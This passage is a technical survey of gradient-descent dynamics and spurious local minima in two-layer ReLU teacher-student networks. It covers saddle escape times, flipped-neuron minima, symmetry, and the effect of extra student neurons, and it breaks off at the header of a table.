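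The neurons turn at a rate proportional to 1/|w|, so very short vectors reach the bisector almost at once. They then lengthen. If both lie exactly on the bisector, with lengths r₁ and r₂, gradient flow gives

dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = (r₊ − r₁ − r₂)/2

The total length approaches r₊ exponentially and comes within 1% of it after about 4.6 units of time. The difference between the two lengths never changes, so two vectors that start short grow to nearly the same length, r₊/2. For orthogonal teachers, this length is about 0.755, which gives Tian's overlap of 0.534.

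Li and colleagues prove that training from a small enough Gaussian initialisation comes arbitrarily close to this symmetric saddle, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially in d. How small the initialisation must be depends on the dimension and on how close to the saddle training must come. Even a good starting direction doesn't prevent this detour. In Tian's simulations, a student that started with the teacher's weights scaled down to a thousandth still moved towards the saddle before specialising.

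### How the neurons split

The Hessian at the symmetric saddle shows which movements grow. Its eigenvalues depend on one number,

μ = 4 sin(α/2)/(π r₊)

which is about 0.596 for orthogonal teachers.

| Movement of the two neurons | Eigenvalue | For orthogonal teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Apart along e₂ | −μ | −0.596 |
| Apart in a direction outside the teacher plane | −μ/2 | −0.298 |
| One longer and the other shorter, along e₁ | 0 | 0 |
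| Together along e₂ | 1 − μ | 0.404 |
| Together in a direction outside the teacher plane | 1 − μ/2 | 0.702 |
| Together along e₁ | 1 | 1 |

We can derive the negative eigenvalues by looking at inputs on the boundary of the neurons' active region. Moving the neurons apart by equal and opposite amounts doesn't change w₁ + w₂. For nearly parallel neurons, the student's average squared output depends only on this sum, up to third order, so it stays the same. But the student's correlation with the teacher rises. On the boundary, z₁ is zero and the student outputs zero, while the teacher outputs sin(α/2)|z₂|. Moving the neurons apart makes one of them active on a thin wedge of inputs on each side, where the teacher's output is positive.

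For a tilt along e₂, the gain in correlation is proportional to the average of |z₂| · z₂² = |z₂|³, because the wedge is widest where the teacher's output is largest. For a tilt outside the plane, the wedge's width is independent of the teacher's output, and the gain is proportional to the average of |z₂|. For a standard Gaussian, the average of |z₂|³ is twice the average of |z₂|, so a split along e₂ grows twice as fast as one outside the plane.

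Only one such direction lies in the teacher plane, though, while d − 2 lie outside it. If the neurons split only outside the plane, they can end at a mirror-image saddle, which has a lower loss than the symmetric one. For orthogonal teachers, the eigenvalue at this saddle for a split along e₂ is only about −0.24, so a run that passed close to it would go through a second long plateau.

Li and colleagues show that training from some starting points always stays at least a certain distance from the mirror-image saddles. This requires the two neurons' components along e₂ to start with opposite signs, which happens in half of all Gaussian starts. If each of a neuron's components outside the plane is at most some multiple of its component along e₂, the split outside the plane stays within the same multiple of the split along e₂. The guaranteed distance depends on this multiple and on the dimension,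 so it may be very small.

The theorem that gradient flow converges to the teacher from almost every starting point holds without such conditions. Its proof shows that both student vectors stay nonzero, and combines the list of critical points with the stable-manifold argument. Like that argument, the theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

### How long the split takes

A rough calculation gives the length of the delay. Let r be the length of each student vector while both are near the bisector, and δ the distance between them along e₂. The boundary argument gives

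dδ/dt = (2 sin(α/2)/(πr)) δ

While the vectors are short, r grows at the rate r₊/2. Dividing the growth rate of δ by that of r gives dδ/dr = μδ/r, so δ grows in proportion to r^μ. Since μ is below 1, the vectors lengthen faster than they separate, so the angle between them shrinks even though the distance grows.

If the vectors start with length r₀ and distance a along e₂, they reach the saddle with a distance of about a/r₀^μ. From then on the distance grows as e^(μt), so the time until the split is visible is about

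T = (1/μ) log(r₀^μ/a)

Li and colleagues prove that this formula is correct up to an error that doesn't depend on the dimension. The theorem requires the following:

- The lengths of the two starting vectors differ by at most a constant factor.
- The average starting length is small compared with 1/√d, with an additional logarithmic factor.
- The starting distance a is at least a constant times r₀/√d.
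- Both neurons start with a positive component along e₁, and their components along e₂ have opposite signs.

Independent Gaussian weights satisfy the sign conditions in one start out of eight, whatever the dimension. For such a start with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

T = (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d + a bounded error

With orthogonal teachers, making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 1.6 units of time, and multiplying the dimension by ten adds about 1.2. The dimension matters because random vectors with a fixed σ are longer in higher dimensions. They need to grow less to reach the saddle, so the split along e₂ has grown less by then.

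Li and colleagues ran simulations from random starts with σ = 0.0001 and measured the time until the student vectors were a combined distance of 0.1 from the bisector line. The fitted slopes of this time against log d ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, close to the predicted 0.5. Since the starts were random, the logarithmic delay probably doesn't depend on the sign conditions. There is still no proof that covers the whole run from a random start with high probability.

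The delay also depends on the angle between the teacher vectors:

| Teacher angle | Loss at the symmetric saddle | μ | Time for the split to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.089 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| 60° | 0.029 | 0.36 | 6.4 |
| 30° | 0.0038 | 0.17 | 14 |
| 10° | 0.00014 | 0.056 | 41 |

Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found the same trend for online training of networks with fixed output weights. Gradient descent took longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors were more correlated. In the two-neuron ReLU case, the loss during this longer delay is also much smaller, because one neuron can closely approximate two nearly parallel ones. A run that stops at a loss of 0.0001 may therefore never have broken the symmetry.

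### Wider angles and other teachers

The list of critical points remains complete for obtuse angles α up to about 127.5 degrees, the solution of tan(α/2) = π − α/2. Li and colleagues prove this, but they state their convergence theorem only for angles up to 90 degrees.

When the teacher angle exceeds 127.5 degrees, the correlation with the teacher is no longer highest at the bisector, and new critical points appear. At these points, both student vectors point in the same direction, between the bisector and one of the teacher vectors. For a teacher angle of 150 degrees, for example, the teacher vectors lie 75 degrees from the bisector and the student vectors about 67 degrees from it. These points are also strict saddles, because the boundary argument applies to any two parallel student neurons. The list of critical points may be incomplete at these angles, so spurious local minima remain possible.

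The order of learning also depends on the two teacher neurons being equally strong. If they have different positive output weights c₁ and c₂, the average of z₂ times the teacher's output is sin(α/2)(c₁ − c₂)/2, so the expansion gains a linear term in z₂. Gradient descent then pushes small student neurons along e₂ from the start, towards the stronger teacher neuron. The classification doesn't cover teachers with unequal output weights.

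It doesn't cover output weights of opposite sign either. The boundary argument requires the teacher's output to be nonnegative, and two teacher neurons with opposite signs can produce true local minima. In Tian's simulations with fixed output weights of mixed sign, the student failed to reach the teacher even when those weights were correct.

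## Why do true local minima appear in networks with more neurons?

With two neurons, every bad critical point in the earlier list was a saddle. With six or more, some are true local minima, and gradient descent ends in these minima more often as the networks get wider. In the minima that training reaches, at least one student neuron points roughly away from the teacher neuron it should match, and the other neurons offset most of the error by tilting slightly. In a wider network, each of them has to tilt less, so the arrangement has a lower loss.

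Student and teacher have equal width k here. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and there are no biases.

### The theorem for 6 to 20 neurons

Safran and Shamir prove that if the teacher is orthonormal and every output weight is 1, the population loss has spurious local minima for every width from 6 to 20. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach the teacher, so they had no candidate minimum to test. They didn't check any network wider than 20.

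The theorem is for d = k, but it extends to any larger input dimension. Padding the weight vectors with zeros keeps the gradient just as small and all the Hessian's eigenvalues positive.

Spurious minima can also exist when the teacher is only approximately orthonormal. In high dimensions, k random Gaussian vectors are nearly at right angles and have nearly equal lengths. Up to rotation and rescaling, the loss surface for such a teacher differs only slightly from the one for an orthonormal teacher, and the minima persist when the difference is small enough. For a random teacher, spurious minima therefore exist with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)). The result gives no explicit value for how large d must be. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, tested input dimensions of 196, 392 and 784. The final losses clustered around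 the values for an orthonormal teacher, more tightly as the dimension grew.

### Trapping a minimum in a tiny ball

To prove that a local minimum lies close to the point w where gradient descent stopped, Safran and Shamir need three bounds:

- The gradient at w has length at most ε.
- Every eigenvalue of the Hessian at w is at least λ, and λ is positive.
- Near w, the third derivative of the loss in any direction is at most B in size.

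By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t from w in any direction gives a loss of at least

L(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

At distance t from the centre, the slope can lower the loss by at most εt, while the curvature raises it by at least λt²/2. If ε is small enough, the rise exceeds the drop at a distance of about 2ε/λ, where the cubic term is still negligible. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of that radius than at its centre. The lowest point of the closed ball must therefore lie inside the sphere, which makes it a local minimum.

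For six neurons, λ is about 0.0047 and the radius is about 10⁻⁷. The loss hardly varies in such a small ball, so the minimum has a loss of about 0.025 and can't be global.

The eigenvalue bound was the hardest to verify with guaranteed precision. Safran and Shamir computed an approximate eigenvalue decomposition in ordinary arithmetic, then rigorously bounded its distance from the true Hessian. By Weyl's inequality, each approximate eigenvalue differs from the true one by at most that distance. They also checked that the ball contains no point where a weight vector is zero or two neurons coincide, because the third derivative may not exist at such points.

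### How often gradient descent gets trapped

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each width, with a step size of 0.1. They used Xavier initialisation, which here draws every weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/k, so student vectors start with a length of about 1. A run stopped when the gradient for every neuron had norm at most 10⁻⁹. Huang and colleagues later repeated the measurement with 10,000 runs per width, using equations for the overlaps between neurons instead of the weights.

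| Neurons | Runs ending in a spurious minimum (Safran and Shamir) | The same (Huang and colleagues) | Average loss at the minima (Safran and Shamir) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.025 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.022 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.021 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 71.7% | 0.023 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 0.027 |
| 18 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.029 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 0.033 |

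The two sets of results agree well. Successful and failed runs were also easy to tell apart, since no run in Safran and Shamir's experiment stopped at a loss between 0.001 and 0.01. The computer verified almost every point above that range as a true minimum. The main exception at equal width was k = 20, where 0.9% of runs ended at points the computer could not verify.

Sandbrink and colleagues also found that success becomes rarer as the teacher gets more neurons, in networks with biases and finite data.

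### One neuron the wrong way round

All three failed runs with six neurons ended at the same minimum, apart from the order of the neurons and coordinates. Let the teacher vectors v₁ to v₆ lie along the coordinate axes. Student neuron 1 has a component of −0.60 along v₁ and 0.22 along each of the other teacher vectors, so it points 140 degrees away from v₁. Each of the other five neurons has a component of 0.99 along its own teacher vector, 0.31 along v₁ and −0.05 along each of the remaining four, so it points only 18 degrees away from its own teacher vector.

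Huang and colleagues call neuron 1 anti-aligned and explain the minimum by a compensation mechanism, in which the aligned neurons offset its error. An identity for ReLU shows how this works:

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

If neuron 1 points exactly the wrong way, it outputs ReLU(−x₁) where the teacher outputs ReLU(x₁). Its crease is in the right place, and only the linear function x₁ is missing. The other neurons can supply this function together:

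1. Each of the other k − 1 neurons tilts slightly, adding a small component c along v₁. Neuron j then outputs ReLU(x_j + c x₁).
2. When neuron j is active, this adds about c x₁ to its output. When it is inactive, it adds almost nothing.
3. About half of the k − 1 neurons are active on a typical input, so together they add about (k − 1)c x₁/2.
4. With c = 2/(k − 1), the sum is x₁, and the student's output is close to the teacher's.

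A small error remains because the number of active neurons varies from input to input. The sum is therefore sometimes too large and sometimes too small, by about x₁/√k, which gives a loss of about 1/(2k). If the flipped neuron also tilts by 4/(πk) towards each of the other teacher vectors, about 40% of this loss disappears, leaving

(½ − 2/π²)/k ≈ 0.297/k

This explains why the minima appear only in wider networks. With three neurons, c would be 1, so the two aligned neurons would have to tilt by 45 degrees and would no longer match their own teacher vectors. With 20 neurons, a tilt of 6 degrees is enough.

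It also explains why the flipped neuron doesn't turn round. Once the others supply x₁, the missing part of the teacher's output is ReLU(x₁) − x₁ = ReLU(−x₁), and the flipped neuron already supplies exactly this. In a wide network, where the loss at the minimum is close to zero, we can compare the ways out:

- Turning only the flipped neuron to v₁ leaves an error of x₁ and raises the loss to about ½.
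- Removing only the tilts of the other neurons has the same effect.
- Suppose the flipped neuron shrinks to zero and regrows in the right direction, while the others remove their tilts at a matching rate. The linear part of the output stays correct, but halfway there is no crease at x₁ = 0, and the loss is about ⅛.

The six-neuron minimum behaves similarly. Changing neuron 1's component along v₁ from −0.60 to 0.60, with everything else fixed, raises the loss from 0.025 to at least 0.16. These are only particular routes, but the verified Hessian provides evidence that every small move raises the loss.

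If this account is right, similar minima should occur for any activation σ for which σ(z) − σ(−z) is linear. Leaky ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, have this property. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, found the same weight patterns with these two as with ReLU. For the S-shaped error function, the difference is 2σ(z), which is not linear, and Huang and colleagues saw no flipped neurons in a few runs with it.

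### The symmetry that survives

The six-neuron minimum has 36 weights but only five different values. Arjevani and Field explain this pattern by symmetry. The student's weights form a matrix W, with one row for each neuron and one column for each coordinate. When the teacher vectors lie along the axes, reordering the rows or columns of W doesn't change the loss. The teacher's matrix is the identity, which stays the same if we reorder its rows and columns in the same way. For six neurons, there are 720 such reorderings.

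At the spurious minimum, 120 of these reorderings still leave W unchanged, all those that keep the flipped neuron in its place. No group of reorderings lies strictly between these 120 and the full 720. Arjevani and Field therefore describe the minima as breaking as little of the teacher's symmetry as possible.

Arjevani and Field tested this idea by training 20-neuron networks 100 times in each of several settings. With an orthonormal teacher and Gaussian inputs, all the end points had patterns of this kind. When the teacher vectors had two or more different lengths, the patterns followed the teacher's reduced symmetry. Inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 also gave symmetric end points, but the symmetry gradually disappeared as they moved that interval towards 0 to 2, even though reordering the coordinates still left the loss unchanged. They had no proof of why local minima tend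 to be so symmetric, and did not check in these experiments that the end points were minima.

The symmetry makes an exact analysis possible. A matrix of the six-neuron type has only five unknowns for any width, or six if two or more neurons are flipped. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, write the critical-point equations in these unknowns and treat the width as a real number. In the limit of infinite width, the unknowns are 1, −1 or 0. They expand the solution in powers of 1/√k to get the weights at finite width.

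Their theorem covers every width from 9 up, for d = k, an orthonormal teacher and trainable output weights:

| Flipped neurons | Minima for each global minimum | Loss in wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | k | 0.297/k |
| 2 | k(k − 1)/2 | 0.595/k |
| 3 | k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 | 0.892/k |
| All but 2 | k(k − 1)/2 | about 0.182 |
| All but 1 | k | about 0.182 |
| All | 1 | about 0.182 |

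For one flipped neuron, the tilts and the loss agree with the rough calculation above. With two or three flipped neurons, the loss is two or three times as large, so each one adds its own error almost independently. In Safran and Shamir's experiment, the average loss was higher with 20 neurons than with 12 because wider students usually had more flipped neurons. The formulas in the table are accurate only for wide networks. With six neurons, the loss formula gives 0.050, twice the true loss.

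Arjevani and Field treat the width k as a real number in these equations, so they can find where the critical point with one flipped neuron changes type. It is a saddle below k ≈ 5.71 and a local minimum above it. This matches Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which six was the smallest width with a spurious minimum.

### Curvature cannot identify the bad minima

Arjevani and Field prove that the Hessian's eigenvalues at the spurious minima in the table equal those at the global minimum, up to terms that shrink like 1/√k. In wide networks, we therefore can't recognise these spurious minima by their curvature.

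*Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) gives the leading terms of the Hessian eigenvalues when the output weights are fixed at 1. For 20 neurons and 20 inputs, to leading order, 379 of the 400 eigenvalues are near 0.09, 0.25 or 0.41, and the other 21 are between about 2.8 and 5.9. The larger eigenvalues grow in proportion to the width. This result is evidence against the idea that good minima are flatter than bad ones, at least if flatness means small Hessian eigenvalues.

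The difference is still visible in narrower networks. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.091 at the global minimum. At the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found, it was 0.0047 for six neurons and averaged 0.038 for 20. The six-neuron minimum is therefore nearly flat in some direction, as we would expect near the width where it becomes a saddle.

### Minima that training never finds

The minima where all or nearly all neurons are flipped are just as real. If every neuron is flipped, student neuron i is approximately

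wᵢ = −vᵢ + (2/k)(v₁ + … + v_k)

These vectors are again orthonormal and have the same sum as the teacher vectors, so the linear part of the student's output is correct. But every neuron now tilts along the same direction, and the resulting errors no longer shrink as the network gets wider.

In experiments, gradient descent from Xavier initialisation never ends at these minima, which Arjevani therefore calls hidden. Arjevani and Field (2022) show in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that training starts at a higher loss than the hidden minima, so a low starting loss can't explain why gradient descent misses them. The expected initial loss is between 0.36k and 0.68k for k neurons, which is at least 7 for 20 neurons, while the hidden minima have a loss of less than 0.2.

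The leading Hessian terms don't explain why training avoids hidden minima either, since they are the same for hidden minima and the minima that training finds. Arjevani computed the next terms and found differences of order 1/√k. These terms determine the direction in which the loss rises most slowly from each minimum, and the weight patterns along that direction differ between the two kinds. This distinguishes them but doesn't show why training avoids hidden minima.

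### Equations for the overlaps

Arjevani and Field's theorem describes the minima but not the paths that lead to them. Huang and colleagues study both with the overlaps that Saad and Solla used, collected in two matrices:

- Q contains the inner products between student vectors, Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ.
- R contains the inner products between student and teacher vectors, Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·vₘ.

If the teacher vectors lie along the axes, R is the weight matrix W from above, and a flipped neuron has a negative diagonal entry.

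Let e(x) be the teacher's output minus the student's, and let Hᵢ(x) be 1 if student neuron i is active on x and 0 otherwise. Under gradient flow, wᵢ changes at the rate E[e(x) Hᵢ(x) x]. Taking inner products with the other vectors gives

dRᵢₘ/dt = E[e(x) Hᵢ(x) (vₘ·x)]

dQᵢⱼ/dt = E[e(x) Hᵢ(x) (wⱼ·x)] + E[e(x) Hⱼ(x) (wᵢ·x)]

The quantities inside these averages depend on x only through wᵢ·x and vₘ·x. For Gaussian inputs, these projections are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the entries of Q and R and the fixed overlaps between teacher vectors. The right-hand sides are therefore functions of Q and R alone, so the equations are closed. For ReLU, each average has an explicit formula involving an arccosine and a square root. With 17 neurons, there are 442 distinct overlaps to track, whatever the input dimension.

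These equations are exact. Both rates are zero at any local minimum where the gradient exists, but also at saddles. Solving for hundreds of unknowns directly is hard, so Huang and colleagues assume a block structure. They divide the student neurons into a flipped group and an aligned group, and assume that neurons within each group have the same length and overlaps. This leaves 11 equations, which they solve numerically for each number of flipped neurons.

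The assumption comes from simulations, in which the squared lengths of the student vectors fell into two clusters. It can't create false solutions, because any exact solution of the 11 equations also solves the full set, but it could miss critical points with a different structure. For 17 neurons, the losses computed this way match the peaks in the distribution of final losses from simulated runs, so most of the minima that training reaches are block-structured.

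To test whether these points are stable, Huang and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights by small amounts and let gradient descent continue. When the student and teacher networks had equal width, the student stayed close to the original point. This evidence is only numerical, but Arjevani and Field proved that such minima exist for one, two or three flipped neurons.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that flipping more neurons requires more compensation, until the arrangement becomes unstable. This can't be true for every number of flipped neurons, since the point with all of them flipped is also a local minimum.

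### Where 10,000 runs ended

With 17 neurons, only 13.09% of 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum. The table compares these outcomes with a simple guess that each neuron independently has an 11% chance of ending up flipped.

| Flipped neurons | Share of runs | Independent flips at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 28.7% |
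| 3 | 18.94% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 7.7% |

The guess fits surprisingly well, but it isn't a theory of the dynamics, since nobody has shown that the neurons flip independently. Each additional flip makes gradient descent about eight times less likely to end at any particular minimum. But for each global minimum there are 17 minima with one flipped neuron, 136 with two and 680 with three, so one or two flips are more common than none.

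Under the same guess, wide students may fail so often because they have more neurons that can flip and each one is more likely to flip. To match the success rates at other widths, the chance of a flip per neuron would have to be about 4% with 10 neurons and 14% with 20.

Extrapolating the guess much further gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ that all 17 neurons end up flipped. That may be part of why no one has seen training reach this hidden minimum, though neurons are unlikely to flip independently in such an extreme case.

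### Noise from fresh examples

The runs above use the exact gradient of the population loss. Online stochastic gradient descent instead uses a new random example at each step, and we might expect the resulting noise to push the student out of a bad minimum.

For high-dimensional inputs, Huang and colleagues show that it doesn't if the steps are small enough. One step changes each overlap by an amount of order 1/d, so the random parts of many steps largely cancel. The equation for R stays the same as under gradient flow. The equation for Q gains one term, which is

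η E[e(x)² Hᵢ(x) Hⱼ(x)]

if time is measured so that the learning rate η drops out of the other terms. If η shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, this term vanishes too. Online training then follows the same equations as gradient flow and gets stuck in the same minima.

Arjevani and Field's experiments suggest the same in a much lower dimension. They trained their students, which had 20 neurons and 20 inputs, by stochastic gradient descent, using a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 new examples per step. Runs still ended at the symmetric patterns with flipped neurons.

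The equivalence doesn't cover learning rates that stay large. At those rates, the extra term is zero at the global minimum, where the student makes no errors, but positive at a spurious minimum. The noise therefore keeps disturbing a student near a spurious minimum, but the argument doesn't show whether the noise can push the student out.

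## Does adding neurons to the student remove the bad minima?

Gradient descent gets stuck much less often when the student has more neurons than its teacher. With an orthonormal teacher of 17 neurons, it succeeds in about 13% of runs when the student also has 17, in roughly 60% with one extra neuron, and in nearly all runs with two. But extra neurons don't remove every bad minimum. For one teacher with only three neurons, the loss has a spurious minimum at every student width of three or more.

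An extra neuron can contribute nothing to the output, split an existing neuron's contribution with it, or help form a minimum that the narrower student didn't have. The inputs are again standard Gaussian, the neurons have no biases and, unless stated otherwise, all output weights are 1.

### An idle neuron offers a way out

Suppose the student is at a critical point with positive loss, and we add a neuron whose weight vector is zero. As before, e(x) is the teacher's output minus the student's. At a critical point, lengthening a student vector doesn't change the loss to first order, so E[e(x) ReLU(wⱼ·x)] = 0 for every student neuron. Only the teacher's terms then remain in the average squared error:

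2L = E[e(x)²] = E[e(x) ReLU(v₁·x)] + … + E[e(x) ReLU(vₖ·x)]

Since L is positive, at least one term on the right is positive. If that term belongs to vₘ, setting the idle neuron's weight vector to εvₘ, with ε small and positive, lowers the loss by about ε times the term. So with fixed output weights, a student with an idle neuron is never at a spurious local minimum.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove a similar result for trainable output weights. An idle neuron then has an output weight of zero, but its weight vector still has a direction, which a small change can turn only slightly. As with the escape neurons of Wu and colleagues, the loss can fall if the neuron's activation correlates with the error, either already or after a small turn. At a local minimum, the correlation must therefore be zero in all nearby directions. With at least three input dimensions, this makes it zero in every direction,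 so the student fits the teacher exactly. The result holds whatever the signs of the output weights.

The result fails in one dimension because an idle neuron that points left can't rotate to match a teacher neuron that points right. In two dimensions, Zimmermann and colleagues give a counterexample with five teacher neurons, two of which have negative output weights. The question is still open in two dimensions when the teacher's output weights are all nonnegative.

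### Splitting a neuron

An extra neuron can also duplicate an existing one. We can split a student vector w into two vectors, αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. Both copies are active on the same inputs as w, and their outputs add up to ReLU(w·x), so the student computes the same function. The gradient for each copy depends only on the error and on the inputs that activate the copy. The split changes neither, so if the gradient was zero before, it is still zero. One critical point therefore becomes a line segment of critical points, one for each α.

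The wider student can now do something that the narrower one couldn't, which is to move the copies apart. Shift one by s and the other by −s, where s is a short vector perpendicular to w. As at the two-neuron saddle, this only adds output on a thin wedge near the boundary w·x = 0. Integrating across the wedge gives

change in loss ≈ −E[e(x)(s·x)² | w·x = 0] / (2√(2π) α(1 − α)|w|)

where the average covers only inputs on the boundary. Moving the copies apart lowers the loss if the student's output along the boundary is too low, and raises it if that output is too high.

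We can turn this into a simple test by averaging over all directions of s. On the boundary, a neuron with weight vector v has an average output of |v| sin φ/√(2π), where φ is the angle between v and w. Some way of separating the copies therefore lowers the loss whenever

|v₁| sin φ₁ + … + |vₖ| sin φₖ > |w₁| sin θ₁ + … + |wₙ| sin θₙ

Here φₘ is the angle between w and the teacher vector vₘ, and θⱼ is the angle between w and the student vector wⱼ. With two input dimensions, the copies can be separated along only one line, so if the right side is larger, separating them raises the loss. With more dimensions, separating them can lower the loss even when the inequality fails.

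Fukumizu and Amari (2000), in *Local minima and plateaus in hierarchical structures of multilayer perceptrons*, introduced this analysis for smooth activations and trainable output weights. Their two copies keep the same weight vector w and divide its output weight a into λa and (1 − λ)a, where λ can be any number. The second derivative σ″(w·x) of the activation takes the place of the boundary, and the result depends on the matrix −a E[e(x) σ″(w·x) xxᵀ]:

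- If all its eigenvalues are positive, splitting a strict minimum gives local minima for λ between 0 and 1 and saddles for λ outside that range.
- If all are negative, it gives saddles between 0 and 1 and local minima outside.
- If some are positive and some negative, every point on the line is a saddle.

A wide student can therefore inherit bad minima from a narrower one. It also inherits saddles, including saddles from students too narrow to match the teacher.

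*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) counts these inherited sets and compares them with the sets of exact solutions. If we leave out neurons that cancel each other, the count is the number of ways to assign n student neurons to a given list of directions so that every direction gets at least one. For a teacher with six neurons and a student with seven, there are 15,120 ways to cover the teacher's six directions and 16,800 ways to cover the five directions at a critical point of a five-neuron student. With 12 student neurons, the numbers are about 953 million and 166 million. Inherited critical sets therefore outnumber solutions when the student is slightly wider than the teacher, but not when it is much wider. These counts don't measure basins of attraction, so we can't infer success rates from them.

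### One extra neuron with an orthonormal teacher

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that, for an orthonormal teacher with k neurons, adding one neuron to the student by splitting the right existing neuron is enough to turn a spurious minimum into a saddle. Before the split, the student must have at most k neurons, and the lengths of its weight vectors must add up to at most k.

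The test above shows why limiting the lengths is enough. The squared cosines of the angles between w and the teacher vectors add up to at most 1, so the squared sines add up to at least k − 1. Each sine is at least as large as its square, so the teacher's side of the inequality is also at least k − 1. The student's side is at most the total length of the other student vectors.

- If some student vector is longer than 1, the others have a total length below k − 1, and splitting that neuron lowers the loss.
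- If none is longer than 1, the others have a total length of at most k − 1. The two sides can be equal for every neuron only if the student vectors are the teacher vectors, possibly with some signs reversed, and the only local minimum of that form is the teacher itself.

Every neuron passes the test at the six-neuron minimum that Safran and Shamir found. For the flipped neuron, which points roughly away from its teacher neuron, the teacher's side is 5.43 and the student's side is 5.21. For each of the other neurons, the teacher's side is 5.26 and the student's side is 4.94.

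Safran and colleagues can prove that the lengths at a spurious minimum add up to at most kn, but not that every spurious minimum satisfies the length condition. They tested the condition with student and teacher of equal width, running gradient descent 500 times for each width from 6 to 100, and another 100 times from starting points with very long vectors. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, usually with a total length just below k. Splitting any neuron turned each of these minima into a saddle.

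This explains why the old minima become less of an obstacle, but it applies only to points obtained by splitting neurons. Safran and colleagues note that a wider student may also have new minima.

### Minima that appear only in wider students

Arjevani and Field found such minima by following the minimum with one flipped neuron as the student gets wider. When the student and teacher have the same width, this minimum exists for six or more neurons. With one extra student neuron, a related family of minima exists for teachers with at least eight neurons. With two extra neurons, the corresponding points are saddles with at least k − 2 independent downhill directions.

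Adding neurons hardly changes the loss at these points. In wide networks it is about 0.297/k at equal width and 0.267/k with either one or two extra neurons. The extra neurons help by changing the curvature. With one extra neuron, the smallest eigenvalue drops from 0.091 to about 0.004, so the minimum is close to becoming a saddle. Arjevani and Field argue that its basin of attraction also shrinks quickly at this stage, because many saddles move closer to it.

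For the hidden minimum, where all k neurons are flipped, one extra neuron is enough to create downhill directions. These are very shallow, with an eigenvalue of about −0.0075 in wide networks, so gradient descent would leave slowly if it ever reached that point. When all but one neuron are flipped, creating downhill directions takes two extra neurons. Arjevani and Field expect that minima with more than one flipped neuron and less symmetry may need more than two.

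### How often wider students succeed

Huang and colleagues trained students with 17, 18 and 19 neurons on an orthonormal teacher with 17, using 10,000 random starts for each width:

| Outcome | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 flipped neuron | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 flipped neurons | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 flipped neurons | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
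| 4 flipped neurons | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With one extra neuron, the family of minima with a single flipped neuron disappears from the results, but the others remain, and the share of runs with four flipped neurons rises slightly. The listed outcomes cover only 81% of the runs with 18 neurons, and Huang and colleagues also show minima with five and six flipped neurons at that width.

They added an inactive neuron to the old minima and repeated their perturbation test. This time gradient descent moved away from these points, as expected from the argument about inactive neurons.

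Huang and colleagues could not find a stable solution with one flipped neuron at 18 student neurons, whereas Arjevani and Field conclude from their analysis that such minima exist. The minimum may have a basin so small that none of the 10,000 runs reached it, and a numerical search can miss a solution. The two groups may also classify a student with an extra neuron differently. The analysis is better evidence about which minima exist than the run counts, which are good evidence about where training ends.

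The paper's success rates are inconsistent. In a comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent succeeds in 64.18% of runs with 18 neurons and 77.50% with 19. Their appendix gives a third figure for 18 neurons, 57.50%, with another 5.62% of runs ending at neither a global nor a local minimum. The appendix has no entry for 19 neurons and no explanation for the differences, which are too large to be due to chance with 10,000 runs each.

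For 18 neurons, all three figures are near 60%. For 19, the higher figure fits other evidence better. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima in their experiments with two extra neurons and up to 20 student neurons, and Huang and colleagues report 99.48% success when they also train the output weights.

One extra neuron helps less as the teacher gets wider. The appendix gives these shares of runs that end in a bad minimum:

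| Teacher neurons | Equal width | One extra student neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 54.6% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 71.7% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 82.5% | 28.6% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

A student with one extra neuron failed about as often on a 19-neuron teacher as an equal-width student did on a 12-neuron teacher. Two extra neurons were nearly always enough for a 17-neuron teacher, but this trend gives little reason to expect that two would be enough for a 100-neuron teacher.

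### A bad minimum that survives every width

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that for some teachers, adding neurons to the student never removes every bad minimum. In their example, the inputs lie in a plane, and the teacher has three weight vectors of length 1, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For any student with three or more neurons, the population loss has a spurious local minimum where all the student's output weights are positive.

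With three neurons, the student vectors at this minimum have the following directions and lengths, and each lies between two neighbouring teacher vectors. The last two columns give the two sides of the splitting test, evaluated at the minimum:

| Student direction | Length | Teacher's side | Student's side | Effect of separating two copies |
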